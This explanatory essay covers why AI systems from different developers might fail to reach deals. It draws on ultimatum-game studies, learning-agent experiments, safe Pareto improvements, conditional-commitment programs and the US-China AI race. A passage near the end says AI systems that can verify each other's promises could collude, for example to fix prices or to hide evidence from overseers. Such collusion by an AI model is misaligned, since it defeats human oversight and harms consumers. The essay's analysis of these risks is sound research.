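A system that fails to reach deals during training usually earns less reward, so it learns to reach them with the partners it trains with. Two systems that train together will therefore tend to learn matching rules. If their developers work apart, each system may learn a rule that works well with its own partners but fails with the other system.

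Torges uses the ultimatum game as a human parallel. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Torges reports that average offers ranged from 42% to 48% among Western university students and from 25% to 57% across fifteen small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran the experiments in the small societies, in which 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Their paper, *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*, puts the average for students slightly lower than Torges does, at 40% to 45%.

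Responders varied even more. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the most common offer was 15%, and responders rejected only one offer out of 21. Students reject offers of 20% about half the time. A Machiguenga proposer would probably do badly against a student, and wouldn't have learned this from playing at home. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above 50% almost as often as offers below 50%, so a stranger there might have been rejected even after making a generous offer.

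That encounter is hypothetical, because people played only within their own society. Some groups were also very small, with the lowest average coming from 15 pairs and the highest from 19, and the experimenters explained the game somewhat differently across sites. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that responders behaved differently across regions but proposers did not. Common measures of culture mostly did not explain the differences. Torges also cites a review that found less cooperation in most studies of people playing across cultures, but he considers this weak evidence because ordinary distrust of strangers could explain it.

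People also leave a margin for error. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) reports that the average offer is 41.5% of the money, while the average responder would accept as little as 27.1%. Proposers can therefore misjudge a responder considerably and still get a deal, though responders reject about 16% of offers. A system trained to win the best possible terms might leave a smaller margin. The human evidence makes it plausible that different upbringings produce different ideas of an acceptable deal, but we can't infer from it how often AI systems would clash.

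### An early experiment on learning agents

In early work, Stastny and colleagues tested the idea on small software agents, which they trained with two methods. One, called LOLA, has each agent account for how its actions will affect what its opponent learns. The other is a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent follows a chosen fairness rule and punishes an opponent that departs from it. The researchers tried two such rules, one that maximizes the total reward and one that also penalizes inequality.

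The agents played four games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, a repeated version of the lopsided concert game and a harder coin game, have several. In the harder coin game, two agents move around a grid, and some coins can be collected only if both step on them together. Collecting these coins gives the highest total reward but benefits one agent more than the other. An agent that favors equality would sometimes let the disadvantaged agent take a different coin alone. After training, the researchers compared pairs that had learned together with pairs whose members came from separate training runs.

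In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the other two, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same rule, and much worse if they followed different rules. These are the scores for separately trained tit-for-tat agents in the harder coin game, where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the rules and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate:

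| | Other agent maximizes the total | Other agent also limits inequality |
|---|---|---|
| One agent maximizes the total | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| One agent also limits inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The two mismatched pairs scored very differently because the agents' positions in the game are unequal, so it matters which agent has which rule. Each agent's rule probably favored that agent in the pair that scored 0.12, and favored its partner in the pair that scored 0.92. If so, different ideas of fairness are harmful mainly when each side's idea favors that side. Developers who choose their own system's rule may well produce that combination.

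The tit-for-tat agents also mistook disagreement for cheating. When one agent took a coin that its own rule allowed, the other sometimes punished it. Stastny and colleagues prove that in some repeated games, two systems with different fairness rules can end up punishing each other forever, each getting no more than it could secure against an opponent trying only to hurt it. Even systems trained with the same method can fail to coordinate. In the lopsided concert game, separate runs of LOLA settled on different concerts.

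The experiment has clear limits. The agents were tiny by current standards and played in pairs. They had no way to talk before they moved, which made the setup harder than reality, but they knew each other's payoffs exactly, which made it easier. The researchers also discarded training runs of the lopsided concert game in which agents trained to maximize the total learned the equal outcome instead. This made the comparison cleaner, but it also removed evidence that a developer may choose one rule and get another. Tests on current language models, which can talk and explain themselves, are better evidence about the systems people now use.

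### Whether the systems could settle it themselves

Torges argues that even systems much cleverer than their makers might not agree on a common rule after noticing that theirs differ, because choosing a rule is itself a bargain. In the river dispute, A gains 20 units if both adopt equal shares per person, and B gains 20 if both adopt equal shares per country. If they put the question to a vote, A would want one vote per citizen and B would want one vote per country. Torges describes these as incompatibility problems "all the way down," because each way of settling the dispute needs another agreement first.

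Clifton suggests that capable systems might use a simulator of wars instead of fighting. If two countries trusted the same simulator, they could draw lots for a disputed prize, weighted by each side's simulated odds of winning. For the river, this would give each side 50 units on average instead of 20. But A believes in equal shares per person and has no obvious reason to accept military strength as the measure of a fair share, so the simulator would solve the problem only after both sides had agreed to use it.

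The regress means that agreement is not guaranteed, but agreement may still be likely. People face the same regress whenever they have to choose a procedure, and they often resolve it through custom or an obvious compromise. The two sides in the river dispute also have good reason to agree. Either side would lose 20 units by giving way on the rule, while a fight would leave A 50 units and B 30 units short of what its own rule would give it. But each can use the same figures to conclude that the other ought to give way.

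Torges also considers a more hopeful possibility, that two reasonable systems might set aside their own interests and work out together which properties a fair bargain should have. Economists have attempted this for decades. Stastny and colleagues summarize the results for four leading rules, the three in the concert table and one named after Kalai and Smorodinsky, and each lacks at least one attractive property. Under the Nash and utilitarian rules, having more to share can leave one side worse off. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules depend on the units used to measure each side's benefit. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the outcome. Two honest reasoners could eliminate many bad rules through argument but might still weigh these flaws differently.

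Even if argument left only rules that gave similar answers, the systems could still clash if they refused offers at a fixed line. If B rejects everything below 50, an offer of 49 leads to war just as surely as an offer of 30. People refuse more gradually. In the data that Schank and Miller review, the rejection rate falls steadily from very high for the lowest offers to very low for an even split, so a small disagreement about fairness seldom prevents a deal. Whether AI systems would refuse gradually or at a fixed line depends on how developers train them.

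The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes in its overview that very intelligent systems will often find ways to cooperate, because cooperation is useful for almost any goal, and that people with capable, aligned assistants will be better placed to work on the problem than people are today. It still gives three reasons not to wait. Alignment may fail early, so that trustworthy assistants never arrive. Early systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors, and habits fixed by then could spoil those talks. Events may also move too fast for anyone to work out a solution. Torges adds that training might not reward systems for being open to argument about fairness. These reasons make a fair case for working on the problem now, but they don't establish that capable systems would fail to cooperate if they had the time and freedom to negotiate.

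### Why always giving way is no solution

A single developer could apparently prevent all such conflict by building a system that accepts every offer, but others could easily exploit that system. If B worked this way, there would be no war over the river, but A could offer B 1 unit and B would accept, even though a war would have given it 20. Torges argues that developers would not accept a system this easy to exploit, and that bargaining can fail again as soon as a system refuses any offers.

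B could compromise by sometimes accepting a low offer. If B accepts 30 with probability *q*, A's average payoff from offering 30 is 70*q* + 20(1 − *q*). A would get 50 by offering an even split, so B can accept 30 up to 60% of the time without making the low offer better for A. But if A offers 30 because it sincerely believes in equal shares per person, the two countries still go to war at least 40% of the time.

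Stastny and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. They built agents that could follow either fairness rule and switched when they noticed a partner using the other. In the mismatched pair that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent. But a flexible agent paired with a rigid one ended up following the rigid one's rule. A developer that expects its rivals to release flexible systems can therefore get better terms by releasing a rigid one, and if every developer does this, the systems will clash as before.

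## What developers could agree on before deployment

Developers could keep their systems from clashing by choosing bargaining rules together before release. Torges expects developers to agree on rules more easily than their systems would later, mostly because developers know less about whom a given rule will favor.

In the river dispute, one system argued for equal shares per person and the other for equal shares per country, and each had enough information to tell which rule favored its side. A developer choosing a rule years earlier does not know which disputes its system will enter. Suppose the developer thinks its system is as likely to act for the larger country as for the smaller. Equal shares per person would then give the system 70 units half the time and 30 the other half, an average of 50. Equal shares per country would give it 50 every time, and a fight would give it 20. Neither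 developer minds which rule they choose as long as they choose the same one, and they can agree on one by talking.

Torges thinks two human limitations may also help. First, people dread losses more than they value gains, and their concern does not grow in proportion to the stakes, so they may care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting a larger share of an enormous prize. Second, negotiators often don't know what the best possible deals are. Torges cites Young's 1989 argument that this gives them a reason to explore options together, whereas negotiators who know the best deals go straight to tactics for getting their favorite. Negotiators without this knowledge may miss a deal that would have been better for everyone, but they are less likely to end in deadlock.

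Some developers already know something about whom each rule would favor. A state project knows which country its system will serve, and a company that sells mainly to one government can guess. Developers will learn more as they sign up customers, so agreement will probably be easiest well before deployment.

### Compatible systems or a joint system

Developers could build separate but compatible systems, or build one jointly, through anything from a shared engineering project to a full merger. To make separate systems compatible, they would have to agree on what shapes each system's fairness rule, such as the rewards and the training environment. They could not simply write the same rule into both, because a neural network holds such a rule only implicitly, in what it has learned. They might also share a separate component that handles bargaining.

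| | Compatible systems | Joint system |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on conflict | The systems still bargain, and can still fail | The partners' systems have no bargaining left to do |
| Backing out | A developer can retrain its own system | Harder once the partners share staff and a model |
| Negotiation | Hard technical standards to specify | Hard questions of ownership and control to settle |
| Enforcement | Cheap if deviating hurts the deviator | Costly, because two organizations must work as one |
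| Power | Stays with separate owners | Moves to one organization |

Torges tentatively prefers a joint system, especially in a close race, because it removes both the bargaining and the race between its builders. But he suspects many developers would choose compatible systems, which seem easier to arrange. This advantage grows with the number of developers, since one more company can adopt a standard far more easily than it can join a merger. Developers can also make their systems partly compatible, for instance by agreeing only on how to respond to threats.

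Enforcement may take more work than Torges expects. A developer that openly abandoned the common rule would hurt itself, as in the concert game. But a developer could quietly train its system to hold out a little longer than agreed and gain whenever the other systems gave way, so even an agreement on compatibility probably needs some inspection.

Torges knows of no case in which organizations merged, or built one system instead of several, simply to solve a coordination problem. Organizations usually write standards for that. Partners in joint projects have wanted to build something sooner, or to build it at all. Britain joined the American atomic bomb project because it could not build a bomb alone, and European countries founded the physics laboratory CERN because none of them could afford the equipment alone. A joint AI project might also speed up development by combining researchers and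 computing power, which Torges mentions but does not analyze. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a merger usually makes the remaining teams more careful, so the partners could use the time they gained to work on safety. They would need to commit to this in advance, because a third developer close behind would tempt them to hurry.

The strongest reason to prefer compatible systems to a joint one is that a joint system would concentrate power. One organization would control the most capable AI, and customers and governments could no longer turn to a rival. The partners would also still have to agree on what the system should do for each of them. With compatible systems, a developer that abused its position would still face competitors able to expose it or refuse to deal with it.

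### Who releases first

Torges treats the developers' own choice of rule as a concert game. If one developer releases its system first, the other can see which rule that system follows and does best by matching it. The first developer gets a payoff of 3 and the second gets 2, but they do not clash.

If both choose at once, their choices may not match. In one possible equilibrium, each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. In the concert game, A then picks Bach 60% of the time and B picks it 40% of the time. They go to different concerts 52% of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 that either would get by always giving way to the other. A credible announcement by one developer would solve the problem by making that developer the first mover, but two simultaneous announcements could conflict.

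Developers that release new versions repeatedly may hold out for better terms, but they can also learn from small failures. Two companies might notice that their systems interact badly and adjust both until they work together, without knowing any game theory. Torges thinks the likelihood of this depends heavily on how fast and how smoothly AI advances, since trial and error works only if the early errors are survivable.

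A close race is the hard case because each developer must choose before seeing the other's choice. When one developer is far ahead, the second can adapt to the leader's choice, but by then the leader may be too powerful for the two to bargain as equals. Developers can retrain a model after release, which makes a close race more like a repeated game with short rounds. Retraining would help unless the first clash was catastrophic or a system had already made a promise it could not withdraw.

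### Guidelines, shared training and tests

The easiest measure would be for developers to share text. Those that train models on written guidelines could adopt the same passage on high-stakes negotiations, and those that use human raters could give them the same instructions for judging how a model bargains. Torges also suggests that developers agree on one measure of joint welfare for their systems to maximize, and on a policy for recognizing and punishing departures from it. The tit-for-tat agents that mistook disagreement for cheating had no such standard.

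Developers could also agree on a procedure for resolving disputes between their systems. In one proposal, called collaborative game specification, each system reports how it sees the situation, an agreed method combines the reports into a single description, and an agreed rule picks the outcome. Two systems that disagreed about whether a threat was serious would then work from the same estimate. Each could still slant its report to get a better result, so the procedure would need some check on honesty.

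Developers who agree on the same text may still produce systems that behave differently. In the experiment by Stastny and colleagues, even separate runs of the same training method settled on different concerts. Developers would learn more by having their systems interact, either in common training environments or in tournaments before release. Regulators could require each developer to test a new system against those already in use, in a sealed environment.

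Such a requirement would favor whoever deployed first, because every later developer would have to adapt to the first system's rule. Torges warns that this could make developers hurry. In the concert game, the first to deploy gains one extra unit in every round, which could add up to a lot over years. Regulators could weaken the incentive to hurry by having a neutral body write the test disputes and the acceptable outcomes in advance, or by requiring the older system to adapt as well.

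The talks would need a host. Torges mentions standards bodies such as the IEEE and ISO, and the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies and civil society groups. A forum that handles several issues at once makes compromise easier, because a developer that concedes on a bargaining rule can get something it wants on another standard. Competition law may limit what rivals can discuss in such a forum.

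### Making failure cheaper without agreeing on fairness

Even if developers never agree on a fair rule, they could still agree to make a failed negotiation less destructive. One way is a safe Pareto improvement (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*), a change in the instructions to negotiators that leaves no side worse off than before, however the negotiators would have behaved.

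In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each sends a representative to decide whether to demand it or yield. Representatives can also choose whether to raise an army. If both raise one, the payoffs are:

| | B demands | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| A yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither side raises an army, the payoffs are the same except that when both make demands, each gets 1 instead of going to war. But if only one side is armed, it invades and gets 5, while the other gets −5. Raising an army is therefore better whatever the other side does, so both representatives will do it.

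The countries can improve on this by giving their representatives new instructions. Neither representative may raise an army, and each must treat the outcome where both make unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The representatives now face the same numbers as in the table, so they should demand and yield just as they would have with armies. Whenever they would have gone to war, they instead both make unarmed demands and each country actually gets 1, while every other result stays the same.

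Suppose each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium. War would have followed in 1 case out of 16, and each country would have averaged a payoff of 0.75, compared with 1 under the new instructions. The countries don't need to know these figures or agree on who deserves the desert, because they gain from the change whenever there was any chance of war.

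Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options does not change how they play. They also assume that the representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options or the scale of the payoffs. Each country must also be able to see the other's instructions and know that they are binding. Each makes its own instructions conditional on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would invite an invasion.

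The representatives must also truly treat the harmless clash as a disaster. A person would find that difficult, but a developer might be able to train a system to do it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a related idea called a surrogate goal. A developer gives its system an additional aim that nobody else cares about, and the system responds to threats against that aim as it would to threats against its owner's interests. An extortionist can then get the same concessions by threatening the additional aim, and the owner loses nothing of value if the extortionist carries out the threat.

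Two sides could instead keep their original demands and agree only on what happens if talks fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops this approach under the name "renegotiation". In the river dispute, A would still offer 30 and B would still refuse, but they would then draw lots, weighted by their odds of winning a war, instead of fighting. This partly answers the objection to using a war simulator. Because the lottery only replaces a war that would have happened anyway, neither side has to accept that military strength determines a fair share.

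The river example also shows the idea's main weakness. Without the lottery, A would rather offer 50 than face a refusal worth only 20 to it. With the lottery, a refusal is worth 50 to A on average, so A gains nothing by raising its offer. Making failure less harmful can therefore lead to more aggressive demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects systems to join such an arrangement only if joining does not encourage the other side to demand more. One possible condition is that each system makes the same demands it would make if the other had refused to join, but the other side would need a way to verify this. The sides might also insist on different safe improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem.

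The desert dispute was convenient because it contained a harmless copy of the war. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method to disputes without such a copy by adding payments. Its example is a game of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9, a lone swerver gets 1 while the other gets 5, and two swervers get 3 each. One driver can also concede completely, which gives it 0 and the other driver 8. It would never do so, because swerving is always better for it.

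The drivers commit to actions and payments that depend on whether each then writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper. If only the second driver writes "swerve", it concedes completely and the first driver pays it 3 out of the 8, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each −2 on average instead of −9. All the payoffs move halfway toward 5, so the drivers have the same incentives as before and neither is worse off. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger. If the players can also sell bets on the result to an outsider, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a safe improvement exists in almost every game except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

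The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that developers or early systems could accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its system from changing its own values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war killed the people who could give that approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The group plans to test models for commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to ask AI companies to keep the option open where this takes little effort.

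### Commitments that depend on disclosure

Private information can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on what is fair. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies systems that could share such information without exposing themselves to attack. In the paper's example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory without knowing whether country 2's army is strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 refuses and goes to war.

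Country 2 could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose country 1 would gain 5 units from a surprise attack on the weak point and lose 10 from an attack on the other place. If it had to guess, it would lose 2.5 units on average, so it would not attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and would gain 5. Country 2 may therefore prefer war to inspection.

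A pair of conditional commitments could solve this. Country 2 uses a program that discloses its information only if country 1's program has committed to a particular deal and to not exploiting the weak point. Country 1's program makes that commitment only if country 2's program discloses. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such programs, the two sides can reach any efficient deal that gives each at least what it could secure if the other tried to punish it, and that neither side gains by changing its program alone. The proof doesn't establish which of these deals they would reach, so developers would still need a common fairness rule or a safe fallback.

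The simplest program of this kind cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it would reject a rival's program that differed by one character. A more tolerant program can simulate the other program, but if the other does the same, the two could run forever. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton have each program occasionally cooperate without simulating the other, and use a shared random signal so that both do so at the same time. This ends the loop but leaves each program slightly open to exploitation.

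The assumptions are demanding. Each side has to know that the code it has read is the code that makes the decisions. Both must start with the same beliefs about what the other might be hiding, which separately trained systems may not do. Reading the code could reveal the secret, so the systems might have to send copies of themselves into a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems had these abilities when they wrote. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that sharing source code may be impractical and that different developers' commitments may not work together. DiGiovanni and Clifton also raise the problem of incompatible commitments, which developers could reduce by agreeing on a common design.

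The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that better commitment tools could also worsen commitment races if AI systems can bind themselves faster than they can verify each other's promises. Developers would therefore have to build tools for checking commitments along with tools for making them.

Systems that can make reliable deals could also use them against people. Two pricing agents that can verify each other's promises could keep prices high more easily than two that distrust each other, and two misaligned systems could agree to hide evidence from their overseers. The sealed environment is a particular concern because it is designed to prevent leaks. Developers could require systems to state every commitment in a form people can read, and could test pairs of systems for collusion as well as conflict. Neither precaution would be complete, since a neural network may hold commitments that nobody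 knows how to read.

### What exists so far

Companies have begun to agree on how agents connect. The Agentic AI Foundation promotes open standards for agents, and OpenAI argues that without common conventions, agents could develop into "incompatible silos." The foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation and has the support of Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Bloomberg and Cloudflare, according to CentrumXP's *OpenAI i Microsoft zakladaja fundacje dla agentow AI w ramach Linux Foundation*. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a simple format for telling a coding agent how a software project works, including how to build and test it. This kind of compatibility does not cover bargaining. A common message format would let two agents exchange offers, but they would still need a way to decide which offers to accept.

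Developers' published rules for their models also affect how agents deal with one another. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the most authority to OpenAI's own fundamental rules, then to instructions from companies that build on the model, and then to instructions from users. Quoted text and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. A message from another company's agent would usually arrive in one of these forms, so the model should treat a demand in it as information and not as an order. This protects the user from a hostile agent trying to take control of the model, but it does not define a fair deal.

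The ranking also matters for any future bargaining rule. OpenAI prefers to make its instructions easy to override where it can, and reserves its most binding rules for dangers such as catastrophic risks. If developers adopted a shared bargaining rule that customers could override, a customer who wanted a tougher negotiator could tell the model to ignore it. A rule meant to prevent catastrophic clashes would have to be among the most binding.

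OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known promise to join forces with a rival. OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

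The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company no longer emphasizes it. In April 2026, Sam Altman published new principles for OpenAI that do not mention stepping aside for a rival. *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (index.vn) calls the change a reversal of the company's position on competition. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes the new principles as more political in tone and more concerned with the present.

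Even in its strongest form, the clause would work least well in a close race. It applies only if another project is about to succeed before OpenAI does, and OpenAI could always believe it was slightly ahead. It also lets OpenAI judge whether the rival is careful enough to deserve help. Two developers that wanted a joint system would need to agree beforehand on how to decide both questions, perhaps by naming an outside judge and a measurable trigger while neither knew which would be ahead.

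## The case for keeping a lead over rivals

The White House answered calls for a slowdown by insisting that the United States stay ahead of China. In mid-September 2026, President Trump called the push a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the country (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). After a summit with Xi Jinping later that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He also ruled out sharing the technology, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

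Amodei and his company hold a milder version of this view. They want democracies to keep a lead, mainly by denying China advanced chips, and to use part of it to work on safety. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Amodei and Trump agree on the need to stop China from catching up, and that Amodei wants a lead "as large as possible." But Trump gives the lead as a reason not to slow down, while Amodei thinks it lets democracies slow down without falling behind.

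### Why a lead might prevent conflict

A developer with a year's lead can spend a month on extra tests and stay in first place, which it couldn't do if its rival were only a week behind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety until its precautions are complete. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, predicts that a neck-and-neck race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate.

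The next step in the argument is that a dominant system has no equal to bargain with. A large and obvious gap in power leaves less room for error about who would win, although the weaker side may still overrate its chances and fight. In the dispute over 100 units, where each side loses 10 by fighting, two evenly matched sides can no longer reach a deal once each overrates its own chances by slightly more than 10 percentage points. If A's true chance of winning is 95%, A can overrate itself by at most 5 points, so B would have to overrate itself by more than 15 to rule out a deal. The gap reduces the risk of war only if both sides can see it.

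Finally, a rival that is behind has little to offer in a deal, because it has few advances to trade and its promise to slow down is worth less if it was not about to win. Trump concludes that there is no reason to share. Anthropic concludes that the lead should come before the agreement, since safety talks with China will go best when the United States has a large advantage. According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks widening the lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits.

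This last step is the weakest, because China can offer or withhold things other than AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, and that American data centers rely on many Chinese components. The deal also can't lock in the American lead. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and they propose that the United States threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

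### How large the lead is

Estimates of the lead vary widely. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, collects several, including figures that Fortune reported.

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | The US leads by at least a year, maybe 18 months; "some people say two years" |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | US models are at least several months ahead |
| Fortune, as Kumari reports | US companies are months ahead in performance |
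| A White House report, as Kumari reports | The US has 74% of the world's computing power |
| Bessent, November 2026 | China is probably many years behind in making its own chips |

The longest estimate of the lead comes from a president defending his policy, and one of the shortest comes from a company that wants stricter controls. A lead in computing power is also easier to measure than a lead in what models can do. Kumari cites data suggesting that some Chinese models can do about 75% of the engineering tasks on one platform for roughly a fifth of what American models cost, although American models are still better at the hardest tasks.

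The size of the lead matters because, as Kumari reports, Amodei accepts that Chinese projects would pass American companies if those companies slowed down by more than their lead. A lead of several months would be long enough for the two-month delay that Lifland expects from his waiting period, but not for the extra year or two he hopes for. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which might be enough for the longer delay.

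Many safety measures need far less time than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. The estimate excludes a long pause, which most advocates of a pause want both countries to observe.

### Chip controls

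President Biden's administration began restricting China's access to chips to contain its AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy partly to a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Chips are convenient to restrict because a few companies in allied countries make the best ones. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

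The export controls have had gaps. Prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, because the law covered sales but not remote use. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under license, and that China had ordered few of them.

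The same policy can reduce one risk of conflict and increase another. By preventing a close race, chip controls may give American developers more time for testing. They also give China a grievance and a reason to expect its position to get worse.

### Why a decisive lead could provoke an attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, but argue that they are reasons not to race. The case assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, AI capability would have to jump too suddenly for other countries to keep pace, and the new system would have to undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

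A nuclear-armed rival that expected the leader to become too strong to fight would see the leader's project as a threat to its survival. It might decide that a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, using hackers or conventional weapons, was less dangerous than waiting. The prospect of a decisive lead can therefore give rivals a reason to attack early, which is an example of Fearon's commitment problem.

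Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack the leader. The first is that the rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, in which case it would not be racing and the leader would have no reason to hurry. The second is that the leader might hide its project, though the construction, power use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. The third is that the rival might prefer to race because it thought it could win, but the race would then be dangerously close and leave the leader no time to spare for safety. Espionage creates a similar dilemma, because a rival that can steal the leader's work can keep up, while one that can't has more reason to attack.

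There could be a middle ground, however, in which a rival steals enough to stay a few months behind and doubts that the leader's advantage would ever be decisive. The United States and China are roughly in that position, and they have not gone to war over AI. Katzke and Futerman also say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore strongest against people who expect one side to win outright.

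Anthropic says the competition has no finish line, but it also expects an advantage in computing power to compound into a durable lead, and it describes a good outcome in which an "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. Chinese officials could reasonably read this as a plan for permanent superiority. A lead of only a year or two postpones bargaining between equals, and the rival has a reason to prevent one that would last indefinitely.

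In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country that races could lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of its own AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the program, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. But they think leaders might take that risk if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

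The main evidence that a country would attack the leader in AI comes from a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, in which the runners-up regularly did so. Players do not risk their own cities, so they may be more willing to attack than real governments.

### Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States build a healthy lead and "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes a government that cares about safety, while the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Trump's promise not to slow down supports their objection. A real leader, unlike the one in the race model, can't be sure how far behind its rival is, so it may keep racing even when no rival is close. It may also fear a disaster less than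 the model's leader does.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they suggest that American talk of a race could start one. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. That spending shows that China wants to be strong in AI, but a country could spend as much on AI for factories, services and weapons without trying to build superintelligence first.

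Katzke and Futerman think both countries would be better off if both held back. They call the choice a trust dilemma, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Suppose each country gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. If the chance that the other holds back is *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* is above about 11%, so even fairly poor verification could give each country enough confidence to hold back.

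The result depends on how much a country would gain by racing alone. If that payoff is 12 instead of 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman would put the payoff low, because the winner would still face the risks of war, of losing control and of a few people seizing power at home. Trump's remarks suggest he would put it high. The two sides could therefore agree on the game theory and still disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

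### What supporters of a lead reply

Supporters argue that a country can't rely on a deal it can't check. Kumari reports that Amodei would accept an agreement only with strong verification, or one so limited that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which other countries could see and tell apart from ordinary ones. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, since AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable, and that training spread across many sites would weaken their case. Their reply is weaker now than when they wrote it in 2024, because companies now use AI to build better AI in data centers that look ordinary from outside. Inspectors allowed in might also learn secrets that a government wants to protect.

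Supporters also cite theft as a reason not to trust restraint. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. China's Commerce Ministry calls the American accusations groundless and says many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS. If Anthropic is right, a leader that slows down without better security may only help its rival catch up. But the slowdown would also leave rivals that depend on copying with less to copy, so the lead might shrink by less than the length of the delay.

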